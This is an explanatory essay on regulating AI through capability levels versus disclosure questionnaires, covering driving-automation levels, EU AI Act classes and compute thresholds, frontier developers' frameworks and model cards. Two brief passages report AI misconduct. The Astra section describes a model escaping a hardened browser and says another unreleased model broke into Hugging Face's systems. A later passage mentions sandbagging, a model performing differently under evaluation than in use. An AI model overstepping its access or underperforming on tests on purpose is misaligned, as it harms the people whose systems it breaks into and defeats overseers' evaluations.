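# Capability levels and disclosure questionnaires as ways of regulating AI

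## What level schemes and disclosure questionnaires are

A level scheme is a rule that sorts AI systems, or the companies that develop them, into a few named or numbered classes and attaches consequences to each. A disclosure questionnaire is a fixed list of questions that a developer must answer in a set format, for the public or for a regulator. Lawmakers, standards bodies and AI companies use both. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classes software that sorts job applications as high-risk, and that classification alone gives its maker a long list of duties. The maker might also publish a model card, a page or two with headings such as "Intended Use" and "Metrics".

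Level schemes and disclosure questionnaires exist because the people who buy, regulate or live with an AI system can rarely inspect it themselves and need someone to describe it for them. A level scheme describes the system with a word or a number, while a questionnaire does so in anywhere from one page to a few hundred.

A threshold is the line between two classes. It can be a measured quantity, such as the computing power used to train a model, or a described capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Self-classification means that the developer, not a regulator, decides which class its system falls into, and all three schemes below start that way. A boundary case is a system that competent people applying the same rule could place in different classes. Gaming means changing a measurement, a description or a design to get a better class or a better-looking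 answer without reducing the risk.

### Three level schemes

The best-known levels are those for automated driving. SAE International, an engineers' association, defines six of them in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard usually called J3016. A feature's level depends on whether the person or the system steers and controls speed, watches the road and reacts to it, and takes over when something fails. It also depends on whether the feature works only under certain operating conditions, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times of day for which its maker designed it (the "operational design domain").

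| Level | Name | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and reacts | Takes over after a failure | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Driver and system (one of the two tasks each) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
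| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | A user who stays ready to drive | Limited |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The role of the person in the driver's seat changes most between Levels 2 and 3 and between Levels 3 and 4. At Level 2 the driver has to supervise constantly. At Level 3 the user can stop watching the road but must respond to an alert to take over, and at Level 4 the user can be asleep. Each level applies to a single feature, so one car can offer Level 1 cruise control and Level 4 valet parking. The manufacturer assigns the level based on its stated design intent for the feature.

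SAE International describes its levels as informative and technical, and the standard imposes no requirements. It becomes a level scheme in the full sense only where a law or company policy attaches duties to the levels. SAE expected this use, and the standard's listed purposes include settling questions of scope in laws and regulations.

The EU's AI Act had legal consequences from the start. The European Commission's *AI Act*, its public guide to the law, sets out four classes:

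- Prohibited practices. There are nine, among them social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and, since December 2026, "nudification" apps.
- High-risk systems. The law permits these but puts the heaviest duties on them, such as managing risks, keeping technical documentation and arranging human oversight. Exam scoring, credit scoring and CV sorting are in this class.
- Systems with transparency duties. Makers of chatbots and of tools that generate images, sound or text have to let people know that they are dealing with a machine or with its output.
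- Everything else, which the Act leaves alone.

General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Google's Gemini, have separate rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, says the law regulates systems by the risks they pose and these models by their capabilities. A recruitment tool built on Gemini therefore falls under both sets of rules, with Google responsible for the model and the tool's maker for its use in recruitment.

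*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union signed on 8 July 2026, postponed some of the Act's duties, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products begin in August 2028.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have written their own level schemes. (Statutes define "frontier developer" by computing power and sometimes also by revenue.) The schemes name a dangerous capability and call for stronger safeguards once a model has it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the company's levels to two. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open new ones.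 In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that a coming model might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and that the company had put stricter safeguards around it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table of four such thresholds. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that could automate or dramatically speed up research, and the company's working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. For each threshold, the table lists the safeguards Anthropic plans for itself and, in a separate column, the measures it thinks the whole industry should take, which it does not promise to follow alone. In the industry column, Anthropic replaced its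 earlier numbered safety levels with a request that developers give a strong written argument that the risk is under control, so even this level scheme now somewhat resembles a questionnaire.

### The headings of a model card

The model card is the most widely copied questionnaire in AI. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) as a one- to two-page record with nine headings, to be released with every trained model.

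| Heading | What the developer writes there |
|---|---|
| Model Details | Who built the model, when, which version and type, under what licence, where to send questions |
| Intended Use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings across which performance may vary |
| Metrics | The measures of performance, the reasons for choosing them, and any cut-off scores |
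| Evaluation Data | The datasets behind the tests, and why the developer chose them |
| Training Data | The same for training, or at least how the data divide among groups |
| Quantitative Analyses | Results for each factor, and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical Considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, and steps taken against them |
| Caveats and Recommendations | Gaps in the testing, and advice for users |

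The results by group are the most important part of a card. One of the paper's two sample cards describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. Among older men, an unusually large share of the faces it labelled as smiling were not smiling, which a single accuracy figure for everybody would have hidden. The other card compares two versions of a program that scores how toxic a comment is. The early version handled comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" badly, and the later one did much better.

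Mitchell and colleagues intended the cards for seven kinds of reader, including machine learning specialists, policymakers and the people whom a model affects. They acknowledged that a card is only as accurate as its author is honest, and doubted that anyone could soon standardize the format enough to prevent misleading answers. They also made an exception under Training Data for developers who regard the data as proprietary. Their own toxicity card uses this exception. Its entry opens with the word "proprietary" and then describes the sources in general terms.

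A system card is a longer document, usually published with a release, about the whole system people will use, including the filters, tools and access rules around the model. It reports what the developer tested, often including the dangerous capabilities that company thresholds name, and the safeguards in place. In February 2026 Anthropic also introduced Risk Reports. It has committed to publishing one every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal model that adds significant risk. Anthropic says these reports overlap a good deal with system cards, but each must also assess the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can request an outside review of a Risk Report.

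### Where the two forms come from

Level schemes for automation go back to 1978, when the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The scale ran from a person doing the whole job to the computer deciding everything. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues later refined it into a model with types of automation as well as levels. Both were aids for designers dividing work between a person and a machine.

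In 2013, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) published categories of car automation running from "driver only" to "full automation", and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published five levels, from 0 to 4. SAE International issued its own standard, J3016, in January 2014. It largely followed the German categories but added a sixth, highest level for a car that can drive wherever and whenever a human can. SAE has revised J3016 three times, most recently in 2021. Similar scales now exist for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by taking actions as well as producing text. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, cites the undersea scale and J3016 as predecessors and calls for stricter controls at higher levels of autonomy.

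Disclosure questionnaires for AI derive from the datasheets that makers of electronic components publish to show how a part performs under various test conditions. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues borrowed the idea in *Datasheets for Datasets*, a list of questions for anyone who releases data for machine learning. Gebru also helped write the paper that introduced its companion, the model card, later that year. That paper also cites precedents in medicine and car safety. US regulators have required drug trials to report results by age, race and gender since 1998, and crash tests began using female dummies only after researchers found that women suffered more serious head injuries in side impacts.

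The undersea scale helped engineers design a machine, and the datasheet helped buyers choose a part, so neither level schemes nor disclosure questionnaires began as regulation. Much of the trouble with both comes from using them for more than those purposes.

### One hiring agent, described both ways

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that screens job applicants. The agent reads each CV, scores it against the job description and emails a rejection to everyone below a cut-off. It then draws up a shortlist from the rest, and a recruiter must approve the shortlist before any invitation goes out. Existing rules would apply to such an agent.

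The AI Act classes the tool as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses, *Annex III*, includes systems that "analyse and filter job applications" in point 4(a). The recruiter's approval does not change the class. The European Commission's *Employment* includes a worked example of a very similar ranking tool whose recruiters can review and override every result. The Commission still classes it as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision. The law firm McCann FitzGerald also warns employers in its *Employment Spotlight* that, under the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, a human in the loop does not by itself change the class.

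There is no official scale for the agent's autonomy, but *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role that remains for the user. At level 1, the user plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2, the two collaborate. At level 3, the agent leads and consults the user about preferences. At level 4, it needs the user only to approve important actions or clear an obstacle, and at level 5, the user can only watch and switch it off. The screening agent is at level 4 because it waits for approval of its shortlist. Its maker could bring it down to level 3 without changing the model or the agent's EU class, by having it show the recruiter its criteria and ask for changes along the way. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability.

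A level number means little unless the reader knows which scale it comes from, because scales define their levels differently. On one scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, level 1 means a single automated task and level 2 means a range of them, which would put the screening agent at about level 2. Scales also use the same word for different roles. Feng and colleagues call the user a "consultant" at level 3, while another scale in the compendium uses the word for the AI at level 2.

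Now the same agent as a questionnaire might describe it, with eight plain questions and answers of the kind its maker could give.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is it for? | Shortlisting applicants for office and warehouse jobs. It is not for senior posts or promotions. |
| Who is affected? | Everyone who applies, about 40,000 people a year. |
| What does it decide alone? | It rejects applicants below the cut-off score, about 70% of the total. |
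| Who can override it? | A recruiter can change the shortlist, and can reopen a rejection within 30 days. |
| What information does it use? | The CV, the application form and the job description. Another company supplies the language model and does not disclose its training data. |
| How did you test it? | On 2,000 past applications. It agreed with our recruiters on 81% of them. |
| For whom does it work worse? | It rejects applicants over 55 more often than our recruiters did. We have no results for disabled applicants. |
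| What can an applicant do about a mistake? | Write to the address in the rejection email. A recruiter answers within ten working days. |

A compliance officer can act on the label "high-risk" without reading anything about the product. But the label also covers exam scoring and a camera system that tests the eyesight of would-be pilots. The officer couldn't tell from it that this agent rejects 70% of applicants without human review, or that it treats older people more harshly.

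The autonomy level gives information about the recruiter's role but almost none about the applicants. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the request, so their scale leaves out the applicants, who have the most at stake. Even for the recruiter, level 4 describes only part of the work. It fits the shortlist, but nobody approves the rejections, so for those the recruiter is closer to the observer of level 5.

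The eight answers cover all of this, and they are the better description for somebody who wants to understand the agent. But they have no consequences, because no rule determines whether 81% agreement is good enough or requires the maker to do anything about the over-55s. The maker also wrote the answers, and could truthfully write "A recruiter can reopen a rejection" even if no recruiter ever has. An employer could use the answers to compare two such products only if both makers had run the same test.

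### What a description is for

People disagree about level schemes and disclosure questionnaires partly because they want different things from a description. A description can serve three purposes, and it may serve one well without serving the others.

A rule that triggers duties needs a threshold that everyone can identify in advance, and levels are the natural way to set one. A questionnaire triggers only the duty to answer it, unless someone attaches a condition to one of the answers.

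A level or a questionnaire can inform users and the people a system affects. A level is quick to read, but readers may infer more from it than it was meant to convey. A questionnaire contains more information but takes more effort to read, and a recruiter, an applicant and an engineer would each want different parts of it.

It can also let outsiders check the developer, but only if it makes a claim that somebody else could show to be false. Some levels do. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks with no user present, then with more and more help until it reaches a pass mark. The screening agent would stall in the first round, waiting for an approval that nobody gives, and finish in the next, which would confirm level 4. The SAE levels have no such test because they rest on design intent. Questionnaire answers also vary in whether they can be checked.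 An outsider can rerun the test behind "81% on this public dataset" but has no way to check "we take fairness seriously", which is why Mitchell and colleagues asked for public test data and recommended third-party audits alongside the cards.

Supporters of levels and supporters of questionnaires disagree on five points where there is evidence to go on:

1. Misuse of the labels: whether companies and the press stretch a level beyond its definition, and whether the scheme itself invites this.
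2. Boundary cases: how many real systems fit no class cleanly, and what it costs to settle where they belong.
3. Gaming of thresholds: whether developers adjust a product or a measurement to land on the cheaper side of a line.
4. The quality of the answers: whether developers who face a questionnaire fill it in fully and truthfully.
5. What lay readers understand: whether people without training take the right meaning from a level or from a page of answers, and whether they act on it.

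## The case for levels

Supporters of levels start from the problem that when a law puts duties on only some developers, each developer has to find out whether it is covered, preferably before it has spent the money on a model. A questionnaire doesn't remove this problem, since somebody still has to decide who must fill it in.

### When a fixed line is worth the cost

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow explains when a bright-line rule is worthwhile. He distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because the legislature decides what counts as too fast before anyone drives, whereas a ban on "excessive speed" is a standard because a court decides this afterwards, case by case. A rule costs more to write, but a standard costs more each time someone uses it, and its users include everyone who pays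 a lawyer to guess what it means as well as the few who end up in court.

The choice therefore depends largely on how often the question comes up. Suppose a rule costs a regulator €2 million more to write than a standard would, and saves each developer €50,000 in advice. The rule pays for itself once 40 developers have used it. But a rule will also give the wrong result in some cases that a judge with all the facts would get right. If those mistakes cost €30,000 per developer on average, the net saving falls to €20,000 and the break-even point rises to 100 developers.

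For frontier AI, this reasoning favours defining precisely who has duties and wording the duties themselves more loosely. Many companies train or adapt models, and all of them need to know whether the law applies to them. Only a handful train the most capable models, and what they should do about risks such as cyberattacks may change with each release. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett and colleagues similarly recommended that lawmakers begin with high-level principles, have regulators watch closely how developers apply them, and move towards specific rules as knowledge improves. Their reasons were that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. Detailed rules written too early go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Levels are compatible with this approach, since a level can be defined precisely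 while the duties attached to it remain fairly general.

A capability threshold also exempts developers whose systems fall below it. In a 2023 statement on superintelligence, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wanted strict rules for the most powerful systems and none for companies and open-source projects below a significant capability threshold. They argued that applying similar standards to much weaker technology would "water down the focus" on the dangerous systems. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to a proposed national register of models. Its threshold would be low enough to cover the next generation of models but above those already in use, so that nobody would have to register existing systems.

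A law with more than one threshold can increase duties in steps. McKernon and colleagues cite the EU's chemicals law, REACH, as a precedent. It requires a company to register any substance it makes or imports in amounts above one tonne a year, so a small workshop that stays below that amount does not have to register. The safety data a company must supply increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes.

### Counting operations

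The clearest threshold in AI law is based on the number of floating-point operations, such as multiplications and additions, used to train a model. Once the total passes 10²⁵ (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must then assess and reduce the systemic risks, in addition to meeting the documentation and copyright duties for general-purpose models.

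The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a lower threshold. According to the Commission's summary, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission's draft had suggested 10²², according to the law firm Orrick's comparison in *EU Commission* (2025), so the threshold rose tenfold during one consultation. The 10²³ threshold was still in force when the law firm Mayer Brown reviewed the rules in *EU AI Act News* (2026).

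The count is cumulative, and a recital of the Act includes in it all computation meant to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) covers the method. For an ordinary language model, engineers' rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Two of these operations produce a prediction, and about four correct the model afterwards. Generating text without learning from it takes only two operations per parameter for each token.

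Here is the count for an imaginary model with 100 billion parameters.

| Stage | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| An older model of the same size writes 2 trillion tokens of training text | 2 × 100 billion × 2 trillion | 0.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning: the model writes 1 trillion tokens of attempts at problems and learns from them | 8 × 100 billion × 1 trillion | 0.8 × 10²⁴ |
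| Total | | 10.2 × 10²⁴, or 1.02 × 10²⁵ |

The computation used in pre-training alone is below the threshold, but the later stages bring the total to 2% above it. An engineer can check this total against the hardware. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second performs 4 × 10¹⁴ when running at 40% of its capacity. Five thousand of these chips would need about 59 days, which the engineer can compare with the electricity bill or the cloud company's invoice.

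The developer chooses the size of the model and the amount of data, so it knows before training starts roughly how much compute it will use. The AI Act makes use of this by requiring the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and to explain its estimate, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. The law firm Freshfields points out that the notice may be due before training has finished.

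*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains how a developer can challenge the presumption. Under Article 52 of the Act, the developer can submit arguments with its notification that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The maker of the imaginary model might submit benchmark results that put it well behind the leading models. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the classification stands if the Commission finds the arguments too weak. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold, using criteria such as the number of business users. In Kaplow's terms, the Act supplements a rule with standards, so the threshold settles most cases with little effort and the Commission can use its judgement in unusual ones.

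Two further provisions cover models derived from other models. If a developer distils a large model into a smaller one, by training the small one on the large one's outputs, the guidelines count the large model's training as well, according to Technology's Legal Edge. A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For the imaginary model, that would be 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. If the original figure is secret, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Most businesses that fine-tune a model for their own use would fall far below this cutoff.

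The guidelines set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### A poor proxy that works as a filter

Critics object that computing power is a poor measure of danger. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes fast, so a fixed threshold will soon pick out the wrong models. Developers have supplied evidence for this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that advances in reasoning "can unlock new capabilities without as much training" as before. Google DeepMind tests its models with added tools and extra computing power during use, because these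 make a finished model more capable but don't count toward its training compute.

A compute threshold can also catch harmless models. The law firm DAC Beachcroft cites an example from the guidelines of a model that fills in damaged or missing parts of images and was trained with 10²⁴ operations. That is ten times the threshold for a general-purpose model, but the Commission would probably exclude the model because it does only one kind of task.

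The Commission concedes that computing power is an "imperfect proxy", but considers it the most suitable one at present. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), it reasoned that general-purpose models are too varied for anyone to write a precise list of the abilities that define them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, gives a fuller defence. It treats computing power as an initial filter that picks out models that deserve a closer look, but should not by itself determine what safeguards a model needs. Unlike a capability test, measuring computing power doesn't require a working model or people who know how to get the best out of it. REACH similarly uses a substance's tonnage to decide who must send in data, although tonnage is almost no guide to how poisonous the substance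 is. Officials then look at the toxicology and require special authorization for the worst substances.

This answers the objection about catching harmless models better than the one about missing dangerous models. When a harmless model exceeds the compute threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and perhaps submit a rebuttal. When a dangerous model falls below it, nobody has to notify the Commission, which can designate the model only after finding out about it some other way. The Commission may revise the threshold as technology changes, as Freshfields notes, but lowering it would also catch many more harmless models. A compute threshold is a good filter for dangers that come with very large training runs, but it works poorly for other dangers.

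### Lines drawn around a capability

Company policies mostly set thresholds by capability rather than computing power. OpenAI uses both kinds of threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on the computing thresholds in law, but its Preparedness Framework does not. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compares twelve developers' policies and finds capability thresholds among the elements they share.

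The argument for writing capability thresholds down early is that companies face more pressure later. By the time a company can test a finished model, it has spent heavily on training, and a rival may be about to release its own. Everyone deciding whether to release the model has a reason to find the risk acceptable. If the company published its threshold a year earlier, they can still ignore it, but they have to do so in public.

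OpenAI's framework covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, with no human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. At the lower level, High, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before release. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, and the framework tells the company to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

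OpenAI first applied the Critical label in 2026, to a model called Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began to monitor every use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

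The testing lasted until 1 September, when OpenAI gave its verdict in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the answers might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it went from an ordinary account to full control of an operating system. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical and judged the model's new safeguards sufficient. It released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

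This is fairly good evidence for the argument about pressure. A company put its own flagship product in its most burdensome class, said so publicly, and delayed parts of the work. But the threshold wasn't the only cause. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI links a two-week pause in some of its training to that incident as well as to Astra's results. Some development also continued, in smaller training runs under tighter controls. OpenAI itself wrote the safeguards and decided that they were good enough. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

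The Astra case also suggests that a described capability is not quite a bright line. OpenAI had fixed the wording in advance, but somebody still had to decide whether a browser and an operating system amount to "many" critical systems. In Kaplow's terms, a described capability is closer to a standard than to a rule. Applying it took more than three weeks of expert work, whereas counting operations takes an afternoon.

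Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels as its main thresholds. Each is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. One level covers harmful manipulation, which *DeepMind expands Frontier Safety Framework with new AI risk domains* paraphrases as the power to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. The company also sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level to give earlier warning. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response.

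Before releasing a model that reaches the manipulation level, Google DeepMind must judge that measures such as safety training and monitoring have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It must support that judgement with a safety case, a written argument backed by evidence. Before release, it must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to a recommended standard or another it considers adequate. The requirement to reduce the remaining risk applies only to release outside the company, so internal use and further development can continue, whereas OpenAI's Critical level would require safeguards to be in place for both.

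In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels for significant but not severe risks, which get proportionately lighter treatment. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new levels but criticized the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

Both companies allow themselves to take rivals into account. Google DeepMind may judge that its own model adds little risk if similarly capable models are already available with few protections. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is partly reasonable, because a precaution that only one company takes may protect nobody. But a line fixed in advance should keep companies from basing their decisions on what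 rivals do. Supporters of levels can fairly reply that the remedy is to make such policies binding on every frontier developer, as California and New York have begun to do.

### The laboratory precedent

Anthropic took the idea for its earlier numbered safety levels from microbiology, and people who favour levels for AI often make the comparison. The US government's manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, first appeared in 1984 and describes four levels, each adding to the precautions of the one below. At Biosafety Level 1, staff handle microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, on an open bench. Level 2 adds restricted access and enclosed cabinets for work that might throw droplets into the air. Level 3 is for microbes that can kill people who inhale them, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and requires inward airflow and two sets of self-closing doors.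 At Level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle the microbes inside sealed cabinets.

Several features of biosafety levels carry over to AI. The hazard determines the precautions, which must be in place before the work begins. OpenAI's rule for models at the Critical level follows the same principle. Laboratories that handle only mild organisms never have to pay for an airlock. The label also lets an architect design a Level 3 laboratory, a funder make a grant conditional on one, and a safety officer inspect it, without their first having to agree on how dangerous tuberculosis is. SAE International intended its driving levels for a similar use. When OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, it promised outside testers a set of recommended security controls for the riskier work. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*,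 from November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards for the industry, including limits on how far AI may exceed people.

The comparison with biosafety levels is weaker when it comes to deciding which level applies. A microbiologist who orders a culture of tuberculosis knows what is in the tube, and government scientists have published a recommended level for it. Those recommendations rest on a long record of accidents, including 3,921 laboratory infections that the microbiologist Robert Pike had compiled by 1976. An AI developer can find out what a model can do only by testing it, during or after training, and has no comparable record to draw on. What the model can do may also change when a customer connects it to new tools.

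Containment also differs, because a laboratory keeps its organisms inside, whereas an AI company sells access to its model, so most of the safeguards have to work while strangers are using it. Testing AI also has a weakness that microbiology lacks, which is that a model can perform differently in an evaluation than in real use. OpenAI's framework calls this "sandbagging" and lists it among the capabilities that the company wants to study further. A developer that missed it could put a model in too low a class while following its own procedure correctly.

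## The case for structured questions

A biosafety level specifies what people in a laboratory must do, including what they wear. The driving levels start instead from what the machine does. In *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga (2020) call this the levels' central flaw. They had both studied how people work with automation in aircraft and military systems, and they thought carmakers were repeating mistakes that the aviation industry had already learned from.

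### The tasks left over for the driver

The driver of a Level 2 car has to supervise the system constantly, decide when to switch it on or off, and take over at once if something goes wrong. Canellas and Haga call this "leftover allocation," meaning that engineers automate whatever the technology allows and assume a person can do the rest.

The tasks left to the driver may not add up to a job that anyone can do. Researchers have known since the 1950s that people cannot monitor a machine attentively for long. A driver with nothing to do loses track of the traffic and then, in an emergency, has to do everything at once. Over time the driver also gets out of practice and may trust the system despite signs that it is wrong. Canellas and Haga compare the driver to someone on a two-person team whose colleague has all the instructions. The colleague may stop work without warning, and the other person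 must then finish the job immediately and will be at fault for any failure.

The criticism fits the names of the levels better than their definitions. The name "Partial Driving Automation" describes only the machine, but SAE International's definition of Level 2 lists the driver's tasks. The definition does not specify whether an ordinary person can perform them, for how long, or with what help from the car. Canellas and Haga also blame the levels for the design of the cars, which is harder to show, since carmakers could have built the same features without numbering them. One good piece of evidence for their claim is that Thomas Sheridan, who helped draw up the original scale in 1978, has said he never meant it as a prescription for designing automation.

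A regulator could use a questionnaire to ask directly how the driver and car work together, including how long drivers stayed attentive in tests, how much warning the car gives before it hands back control, and what happens if nobody responds. One Level 2 car might track the driver's eyes and slow to a stop, while another might sound a chime and switch off its driver assistance.

### Where a system works, and for whom

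Social scientists who spent several years interviewing developers of self-driving cars have made the related criticism that numbered levels suggest that higher is better and that the technology will advance one level at a time. SAE International has stated since 2018 that the numbers do not rank merit or sophistication, but most people expect a 4 to be better than a 3. Level 3 may even be harder to engineer than Level 4, because a Level 3 car has to hand control to somebody who has stopped watching the road.

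The levels also leave out the conditions that make a system work. Developers applied the label Level 4 to both Waymo's vans in Arizona traffic and the slow shuttles on their own track at Heathrow Airport, though they had little in common. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers on board since 1987, using fairly simple automation, because almost nothing else can get onto the track. On this view, regulators and the public should ask where a system works, whom it serves and what support it needs from maps, roads and other people.

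On 5 November 2026, for example, three of Waymo's Level 4 robotaxis drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles added a freeway restriction to the company's permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), because it had found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five US areas that had them, from Los Angeles to Miami (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026), but kept driving on city streets.

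The cars were Level 4 both before and after the freeway ban, so the label would not have helped someone plan a trip to the airport. The answers to two questions would have helped a great deal: whether the cars use freeways (not at present) and what has confused them (construction closures and police slowing traffic). California's regulators also addressed operating conditions directly, restricting driving on freeways but not on city streets.

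SAE's standard already says that an accurate description of a feature includes both its level and its operating conditions. Defenders of the levels can cite this requirement, but doing so concedes most of the case for structured questions, because the operating conditions are a set of answers rather than a class.

### What ten answers can distinguish

A class leaves out much of what a questionnaire can record. Ten yes-or-no questions allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sets of answers, while a scheme with four classes, such as the AI Act's, distinguishes only four groups. If the sets of answers were divided evenly among the classes, each class would contain 256 of them. The questionnaire carries up to ten bits of information and the class up to two, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

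The real figures are lower, because many answers are predictable. Suppose nine developers in ten give the same answer to any one question, and the answers are independent. Each answer then carries about 0.47 bits, and all ten answers together carry 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish 26 equally likely profiles. Classes lose information in the same way. If 85% of systems were in the lowest class and 10%, 4% and 1% in the others, the class would carry about 0.8 bits.

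Suppose one AI tool marks essays in a national exam, and another marks a weekly classroom quiz and uses the results to choose each pupil's next exercise. The AI Act would class both as high-risk because they evaluate what pupils have learned.

| Question | Exam marker | Quiz marker |
|---|---|---|
| Does the mark count towards a qualification? | Yes | No |
| Does a teacher see each mark before the pupil does? | No | Yes |
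| Can a pupil ask a person to re-mark the work? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the tool give reasons for each mark? | No | Yes |
| Has an outside body tested it? | Yes | No |
| Has the developer published error rates for pupils writing in a second language? | Yes | No |
| Does the developer retest it after every update? | Yes | No |
| Does it keep a record of every mark? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the school carry on the same day if the tool fails? | No | Yes |
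| Does pupils' work leave the school's own computers? | Yes | No |

The two tools are in the same class but differ on eight of the ten answers. The exam marker is much better tested, but a teacher can catch the quiz marker's mistakes before they matter. An education ministry might reasonably worry most about the exam marker, while a parent whose child writes in a second language might worry more about the quiz marker.

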